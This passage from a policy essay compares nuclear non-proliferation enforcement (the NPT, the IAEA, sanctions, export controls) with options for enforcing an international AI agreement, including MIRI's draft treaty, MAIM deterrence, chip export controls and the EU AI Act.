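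On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal from the treaty an "unavoidable necessity". The supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Lawmakers have already registered bills to leave it. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs a parliamentary committee, said parliament could urgently pass one once the leadership decided, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported on 23 November.

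Iran may be making these threats to gain concessions. They also express a grievance that other non-weapon states can understand, since two nuclear-armed countries attacked Iran's safeguarded facilities, and one of them has never joined the treaty. Others argue that Iran brought the attacks on itself by enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its power stations and failing to answer inspectors' questions. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants but left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's uranium.

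### The review conference of 2026

The war also dominated the NPT's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Members meet about every five years to review how well they have carried out the treaty. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single country can block it. Members failed to adopt one in 2015, when the United States rejected plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia.

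Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the 2026 review conference, tried to avoid a third failure by circulating an early draft and cutting disputed passages from it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight. Viet removed paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. An early reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control also disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

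By the last day, one paragraph was still in brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. It called for a prompt return to compliance and ended with the statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

Viet could have put the text forward anyway and made the objectors block it in public. He decided not to, and told reporters he wanted to remain neutral. The American delegate then accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage". Iran's delegate said that 168 students had died in their classrooms on the first day of the war.

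States might have failed to agree even without the dispute over Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Many non-weapon states wanted a firm commitment to new negotiations, but the five recognised nuclear powers, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove it. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be meeting its duty to pursue disarmament.

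The non-weapon states won one dispute by keeping support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the draft over American objections. But the draft had become so weak that few of them were sorry when it failed. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026), who followed the final day in New York, describes widespread indifference even among the NPT's traditional supporters.

A failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. Inspectors kept working after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy is not reassured by this, because he thinks a treaty's strength depends on whether its members continue to accept its authority. His warning is plausible, but the damage may take years to appear. More states could, for instance, refuse stronger inspections or begin to prepare for a nuclear option.

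A review conference can succeed even when relations between the great powers are poor. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the 1985 conference took place when nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and after Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. Washington and Moscow still worked together to reach consensus because both wanted to strengthen the treaty, whereas in 2026 the major powers had other priorities.

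### Establishing the facts and deciding what to do

The same difference in priorities explains much of what happened to countries that broke their promises.

| Country | How the breach came to light | Board's finding of non-compliance | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Defector and inspectors with special powers, 1991 | July 1991 | Forced disarmament, under an embargo that it had imposed over Kuwait |
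| North Korea | IAEA laboratory analysis, 1992 | April 1993 | Imposed no nuclear sanctions until the first bomb test, in October 2006 |
| Iran, first finding | Exiles in 2002, then inspectors in 2003 | September 2005 | Imposed sanctions after 15 months |
| Iran, second finding | Inspectors' long investigation of uranium traces | June 2025 | Old sanctions returned through snapback; no new ones by early December 2026 |
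| Syria | Israeli and American intelligence, 2007–2008 | June 2011 | Nothing |

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The following April, the United States released evidence that the building had been a secret reactor, built with North Korean help. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. Three years later, the IAEA Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, over Russian and Chinese opposition. The Council took no action because Russia was protecting Syria, a close partner, and the reactor no longer existed.

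Once inspectors had a lead and enough access, they could usually establish that a government had hidden something, but they did not always detect the breach first. They missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and learned about Natanz and the Syrian reactor from others. Whether the Security Council acted on a breach depended much more on the permanent members' relations with the government than on the strength of the evidence. The evidence against North Korea was good in 1993, but the Council did not impose sanctions until after the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

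Powerful states also disregarded findings in a country's favour. The United States invaded Iraq despite ElBaradei's report, and left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were confirming that Iran had kept to its main limits. A government that sees this may doubt that cooperating with inspectors will protect it.

The inspectors' work still influenced what states did. The discrepancy they found in North Korea led to talks that froze its plutonium production for eight years. Their reports on Iran helped the United States and European governments persuade Russia and China to vote for sanctions in 2006, only three years after the United States invaded Iraq on false claims about weapons. Reliable findings helped governments that already wanted to act win over others, but could not force any government to act.

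## What could enforce an AI agreement without an international police force

In June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, Miles Brundage applied this lesson to AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, supports an AI agency and thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for establishing facts impartially. The IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but war still broke out. An AI agency might therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

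Brundage expects an agency to work best where governments want the same thing. Few of them want AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easy to build, so they might accept minimum standards and audits. But an agency could not tell them what to do about a government that felt safer breaking the rules. The agency's information might also be incomplete. The United States and Israel agreed that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, inspectors might track the ten largest data centres without learning that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

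### How five earlier agreements dealt with violators

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Akash Wasil reached a similar conclusion by comparing the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify the ban on chemical weapons. Both supply facts that governments need but depend on powerful states for enforcement, and compliance varies with relations between those states. Wasil therefore thinks an AI agreement need not be permanent. Its purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and nobody knows whether they would have ten years or fifty.

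Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements and examined a case of suspected or proven non-compliance under each.

| Agreement | Who checks compliance | Alleged or proven breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | International inspectors | Iran's secret nuclear work, exposed in 2002 | UN sanctions, then the 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018 |
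| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals | Each country inspects the other | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas; both countries said they would keep to the limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors from the OPCW | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021; Russia protected it in the Security Council |
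| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Nobody; members exchange information | Critics accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists | Other members adopted controls of their own; the rules offer no way to expel a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody; members report on themselves | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with over 50,000 staff | Nothing until defectors exposed it, from 1989 |

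The Soviet case is the strongest argument for having inspectors, since other governments could not respond to a programme they had not discovered. The other cases show how much a violator gains when it has a say in the response. Wassenaar members decide everything by consensus, so Russia could block changes to the lists that affected its own trade.

The OPCW has a better rule for short-notice inspections than MIRI's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. When one OPCW member demands a "challenge inspection" of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it. The draft treaty would require a majority of its agency's 15-member council to approve each such inspection, so eight governments could block one by abstaining.

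Wasil and colleagues end by asking which penalties an AI agency should impose itself and which it should leave to the Security Council or to individual states.

### Referral to the Security Council

An AI agency could report violators to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does. The Council can act fast when its permanent members agree, as it did five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

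The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each has a veto in the UN Security Council. The UN Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions, so either country could block sanctions against itself. The Council could therefore put the most pressure on the countries least able to build a frontier model. The United States also rejects any global regulator.

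The United States and China might accept a rule for third countries like the snapback provision in the Iran deal, which kept a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. For such a rule to work against the two countries themselves, each would have to let the other trigger penalties against it, and neither has shown any sign of wanting that.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would leave most enforcement to the new agency's council. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Since no member would have a veto, a majority could order the United States to surrender its chips. The agency would have no means of collecting them, and neither the United States nor China is likely to join a body where other members could outvote it.

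Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, start instead with a council of the United States and China, because they think no AI agreement can work without both. That makes it easier for the two countries to join. It also restores the veto in practice, since neither country can outvote the other.

### Sanctions by a group of states

Governments can also impose sanctions without the Security Council. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) suggests starting with more inspections, as the Iran deal did, and moving on to trade sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets. A country that still refused to stop might become a pariah like North Korea.

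A group of governments can announce sanctions within days, but the target may hold out for years. Iran kept adding centrifuges under UN sanctions, and North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons. Each government that imposes sanctions also loses trade with the target, and a government that quietly keeps selling can take over that trade.

Even so, sanctions could help sustain an AI agreement if the two leading powers supported it. Scher and colleagues expect that an American and Chinese coalition could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refused. This seems plausible for a medium-sized country that depends on both for trade. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders, and few countries could afford to stop trading with the violator.

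### National law against a country's own companies

A government can act much faster against a company on its own territory. It can seize the company's chips, prosecute its managers, or force it to withdraw a model, as the US government in effect did with Anthropic in June 2026.

International agreements often rely on each country to enforce the rules within its own borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to set up a national authority and pass laws to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft agreement would likewise require each country to have an agency that could punish banned AI research severely enough to deter it. Scher expects most companies to report their chips if the law requires it, and hopes that whistleblowers will expose some of those that don't.

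Courts could hinder enforcement, especially of a ban on research. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The government used the act in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Scher says it is still unclear whether such a restriction violates the constitutional right to free speech. A similar ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably face the same challenge.

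National law also fails when the government itself is the violator. The Soviet Union formally renounced biological weapons but kept developing them in state laboratories, which no Soviet prosecutor would have closed. An AI agreement could therefore use national law to control companies, but China and the United States would each still need another way to find and stop a secret project run by the other's government.

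### Sabotage and force in MIRI's draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from MIRI, would allow countries to use force to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Under Article XII, these "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Any party could use force without a prior vote if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence, or was about to, in breach of the treaty's limits. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans, asset restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the agency's council would review the attack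 afterwards.

Countries could not escape these measures by staying out of the treaty or leaving it. A party would have to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement is meant to close a gap in the NPT, under which North Korea could keep what it had acquired as a member. But a government determined to build a superintelligence would have little reason to comply before it left.

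Scher mentions two precedents for such attacks, both in Iran: Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and the air strikes of June 2025. These show that states sometimes attack a dangerous programme, but not that a treaty can make such attacks lawful or safe.

The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says this may require action before an attack has happened. Many lawyers would reject that reading for a threat that is not yet imminent. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so a group of states cannot authorise itself to attack an outsider if the Charter forbids it. Parties might be able to consent in advance to action on their own territory, but a country outside the treaty has not given that consent.

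The promise not to retaliate is also weakest right after an attack, when it is most needed. A government that has just lost its most valuable data centres may believe that the evidence was false or that the attacker wanted to get ahead. The council could rule the attack unjustified and call for sanctions, but only after the damage was done.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that governments could deter each other without such a treaty, under a scheme they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended the scheme against critics.

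MAIM starts from the claim that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals could not trust its promise to use that power peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to start the project.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between the superpowers, but under MAIM the threatened attack comes before the dangerous weapon exists. The threat also does not depend on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centres or chip factories.

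Hendrycks and Khoja think that current AI projects are vulnerable enough to make the threat of sabotage credible. Large data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, many laboratories have poor security, and chips come from a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to allow some inspection, discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a race.

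#### Where to draw the line

Deterrence requires each side to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that recursion might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections would let governments agree on an earlier line if recursion did prove too fast.

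They also say the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

The automation of AI research, however, is less obvious than an attack that shuts down the power grid, because companies automate a little at a time. By 2025 some companies already claimed that AI was writing a substantial part of their code. American and Chinese officials could disagree in good faith about when humans had stopped making the important decisions. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines were a good idea, and one pointed out that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger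 people are worried about. A compute limit is concrete, for example, but a better algorithm could produce a dangerous system below it.

#### The risk of escalation

Sabotage could start a war, particularly if based on bad intelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that regarded its AI project as ordinary industrial research would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack and might respond as it would to any other attack.

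Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without their deterrence scheme. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and rivals who stop it are defending themselves. An agreed escalation ladder would at least let those rivals start with a minor cyberattack, which might persuade the other side to negotiate. *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that an uncontrolled race raises the risk of escalation, but still counts escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence.

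Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that rejecting MAIM would not make the AI race safe, but it is a weaker argument that MAIM's threats of sabotage would make the race safer. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China and the United States could each respond to sabotage with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

#### Hidden and dispersed projects

A government also has to find a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could do this reliably, because better algorithms are not visible in the way that chips and data centres are. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals. Important work may also be spread over many laboratories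 and sites, and a breakthrough could come before intelligence agencies understood what they were seeing. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

Even fairly accurate intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a country has 100 large AI projects, two of which are dangerous. Its rival's intelligence service recognises both, but wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the harmless ones as dangerous. The rival would then have about seven targets, about five of them harmless.

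Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race. They hope the threat of sabotage will give rivals a reason to accept inspections, which would give them better information. That could happen, but governments that fear sabotage also have a reason to hide their work. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began hiding its weapons work.

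Rehman and colleagues also question whether sabotage is enough of a punishment. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, but continuing offers some chance of success, so it may decide to try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continued would also have to pay for better defences, leaving less money for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. They admit that MAIM may only delay a determined rival, but they hope a delay of a few years would give governments time to set up something more stable.

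### How quickly governments would have to respond

Each of these measures takes time, and going through the Security Council can take years. The IAEA reported on Iran's undeclared nuclear work in June 2003, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 42 months later.

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four months. In 42 months it would double about ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. AI that could do an hour's work at the start could do about six months' full-time work at the end. If the length doubled every seven months instead, it would double six times, and the AI could do about eight working days' work at the end.

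This is not a forecast. Progress may slow, and an AI that can work for longer is not necessarily more dangerous. The 42 months also include a long period of European diplomacy.

The 2015 deal aimed for a breakout time of about a year, to give governments time to respond if Iran openly broke the agreement. At the assumed rate, a year allows three doublings, so AI would progress from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a full working day. The Security Council was too slow even by nuclear standards, since another 42-month response would have lasted more than three times as long as Iran's breakout time.

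Nobody knows what the breakout time for AI would be. Brundage thinks some small but important changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous work might take months. Turning off a safety control, for example, could be very quick. Training a much more capable model takes longer and uses hardware that inspectors can watch.

MIRI's draft treaty sets much shorter deadlines than the nuclear system does. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then approved a challenge inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But a very large data centre could exceed the draft's training limit within hours. One run just over the limit would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence, because the limit includes a safety margin. A government that continued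 the run for a week could use up much of that margin before an inspector arrived, so the agency would need people or equipment on site that could detect the run at once and stop it.

A more drastic solution would be to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild the infrastructure for superintelligence. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and rely instead on strict verification and the political will to enforce the treaty. Their plan would give governments an earlier warning than the IAEA often could. Whether governments would act on the warning depends on political will, which was missing when North Korea defied IAEA inspectors in 1993.

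### Agreements that hold without police

An agreement can also last because its members want it to. If two governments each benefit from the other's restraint, both have a reason to keep their word, since either can respond to cheating by leaving. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

The invented values from the earlier case for inspectors can illustrate this if they are now counted per year. Mutual restraint is worth 10 a year to each government, a race is worth 4, and cheating while the rival holds back is worth 16. Compared with mutual restraint, a government that cheats gains 6 a year until the rival finds out and leaves, then loses 6 a year. If the rival finds out after one year, that gain is gone by the end of the second. If it takes five years, the cheat stays ahead for almost ten, and few politicians plan that far in advance. Inspectors therefore make cheating less attractive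 even if nobody punishes the cheat, because they shorten the time in which it benefits.

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied partly on the threat that if one side stopped complying, the other would too. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads and missiles, although inspections had stopped. Each had a reason to avoid provoking a build-up by the other. The United States carried out the threat in 2019, when it left the INF Treaty because it said Russia had broken it. It was then free to build the missiles that the treaty had banned.

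Agreements can also reward members for staying, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology and the OPCW does with chemistry. Wasil and colleagues suggest doing the same with safe AI applications. A country that left would lose access to these applications as well as its rivals' restraint.

But leaving is a clumsy response to a violation when an agreement has many members. If a small country trained a forbidden model, the United States and China would gain nothing by resuming their race. They would need a penalty aimed at that country alone, such as sanctions.

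The threat to leave also fails if a government thinks that cheating once will win the race for good, because it would not fear retaliation from a rival that could no longer catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this situation if one state gains sole control of a superintelligence. Like Miotti, Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would not benefit its builder. But this would prevent cheating only if a government believed that its own engineers could not learn to control one, and that its rival's leaders believed the same about theirs.

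## How market power supports and limits an AI agreement

Even without an international police force, governments can refuse to sell a violator what it needs or to buy what it makes. Nuclear exporters have been withholding sales in this way for half a century, with mixed results.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Khan network and India

The plutonium for India's nuclear test of May 1974 came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT and called the test a peaceful explosion. In 1975 seven exporting governments began meeting in London to agree on conditions for future sales. They included the Soviet Union and France, which was still outside the treaty. Their club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

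The members drew up a list of nuclear materials and equipment that they would sell only to buyers who accepted IAEA safeguards on the goods. They also promised restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and in 1978 France dropped a contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought from Western European companies, the group added ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools. It also began to require non-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material before buying reactors or fuel.

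These guidelines are not legally binding, but each member enforces them through its own export law, which supplies some of the police power that the treaty lacks. For example, a German prosecutor can charge a German company that ships centrifuge parts to Iraq, even though inspectors cannot arrest the Iraqi official who ordered them.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, evaded the controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that was helping the enrichment company Urenco develop centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistani buyers then ordered the parts separately, often before any government had restricted them. From the late 1980s Khan sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network traded through Dubai and ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia.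 Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia belonged to the suppliers' group.

Intelligence services did more than licensing officials to break up Khan's network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. In April the UN Security Council ordered every state to control such exports. The network lasted so long because one person can carry knowledge across borders, and because a control list covers only the goods and countries its drafters thought to include.

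India's exclusion after 1974 hurt its power industry but did not stop its weapons programme. India tested again in 1998, and ten years later a uranium shortage was keeping many of its reactors at about half capacity. By then the United States wanted India as a partner, and on 6 September 2008 it persuaded the suppliers' group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until the last days. In return for the exemption, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated its promise not to test again.

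Supporters of India's exemption could point to the extra reactors under inspection and to India's record of not selling weapons technology. But India gained most of the trade that NPT members had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons, while keeping its own. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption. Suppliers who enforce a rule can also waive it, and they will be tempted to do so for a country they want as an ally or customer.

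### Three companies at the centre of chipmaking

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, doubt that anyone can withhold AI's inputs for long but accept that three companies now dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them and relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

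Khan's customers needed thousands of centrifuges, which are fairly simple machines whose parts they could order from different workshops. Nobody can assemble an ASML lithography machine that way, because it has more than 100,000 parts and many of them come from a single specialised supplier. Finished chips are much easier to move, since a few crates can hold hundreds of them. Supply control is therefore stronger over the machines that make chips than over the chips themselves.

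The United States cannot run such controls alone. When it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it needed the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate, CyberScoop reported. Their companies bear part of the cost of a policy made largely in Washington. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2024, so each new restriction costs it money.

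AI's closest equivalent to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is Pax Silica, which the United States launched with several allies in December 2025. The nuclear group was formed to stop the spread of weapons, whereas the *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Pax Silica's members could one day refuse chips to countries that ignored safety rules, as "Chips for Peace" proposes, but they would first have to agree that safety was a reason to turn away customers.

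### Smuggling, licensed sales and Chinese substitutes

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In principle, 140,000 H100s could complete four simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, but smuggled chips end up with many buyers, which makes a single very large run harder.

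In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth, roughly 5,000 chips at the prices of the time. Members of the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Like Khan's buyers, they used front companies and false paperwork, but the chips were finished goods that needed no engineering on arrival.

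On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 performs about as many operations a second as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026, the Commerce Department required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and limited Nvidia's sales to China to half the quantity it sold to American customers.

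The licences resemble India's exemption, except that the suppliers' group exempted a country it wanted as a friend, while Washington licensed sales to its main rival and took a share of the revenue. There is a case for the policy, because Chinese companies that buy American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington can threaten to stop the sales. But a government that earns money from exports loses some of it when it enforces a limit on them. Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026, so its policy had changed direction twice in less than a year. A country deciding whether to join an AI agreement would want to know which version of the policy it was relying on.

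Beijing had been preparing to manage without Nvidia. It ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and at first discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 80 per cent of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Huawei compensates by linking 384 of its chips in one system, which outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system but uses almost four times as much power. The number of chips Huawei could make was a bigger constraint. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would probably make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

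China is also working on the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, but people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one. If they are right, ASML's monopoly means that the suppliers' refusal to sell will still matter for a few years.

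Nuclear history gives little reason to expect a longer delay. The Soviet Union built a bomb in four years, though Truman had convinced himself it would need decades. China later built atomic and thermonuclear bombs despite Western export controls. Trager told CyberScoop that this record made him sceptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do."

### Open-weight models four months behind

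Open-weight models also limit what a supplier can withhold. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the most advanced models. A supplier that refused to sell access to its newest model would therefore deny a country about four months of progress on average.

In 2023 Paul Scharre told CyberScoop that controlling access to AI models had become more practical because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing them. He also warned that a single leak would undo that control. Since then companies, many of them Chinese, have published strong models on purpose.

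An excluded country could probably do less than the four-month lag suggests. Developers may keep their most capable models for internal use, which would put the frontier ahead of anything on sale. A country also needs chips to run a downloaded model for millions of people. The lag could also grow, because companies publish model weights partly for commercial reasons and may stop. Still, such a short lag suggests that an AI agreement that relied on withholding models would have to penalise violators quickly, because the penalty would soon lose its value.

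### Market access as a sanction

Buyers have market power too. The International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would use trade to give governments a reason to seek its certificates. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export AI chips to that jurisdiction. The organisation would not need the power to punish anyone, because each member would enforce the rule at its own border.

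The proposal draws on methods that already work in aviation and finance. If the US aviation authority finds that a country does not supervise its airlines to ICAO's standards, those airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with serious failings, and banks then make business with those countries slower and more expensive. In both cases a government improves its supervision because its companies want access to foreign customers.

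AI would be harder to stop at a border than aircraft, because a customs officer can see which airline owns a plane but cannot see which AI model helped design a pump or write its software. Importers would have to declare the AI used in their supply chains, and many would not know what was used. An import ban would work best against AI services sold directly over the internet, because regulators know who the provider is.

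The European Union already has this kind of power over AI services. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, whenever a company offers them in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

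That is enough to change how companies document and test their products, but it is much less likely to stop a race. A company that expected a new model to make it dominant could treat the fine as a cost, or give up European sales for a while and continue its research at home. The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where the major powers most distrust each other.

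The EU would also harm itself by shutting out the main suppliers. It relies on providers from outside the bloc for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. European companies keep choosing American AI and cloud services because they perform better and reach the market sooner. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that regulated American technology companies with new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. Excluding American suppliers is a weak sanction if the United States can respond by withholding something the EU needs more.

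### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A seller's government can restrict access to an AI model within days of its release, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer networks. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

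This was the first known case in which the US government used its export powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Earlier American controls covered chips and the tools for making them.

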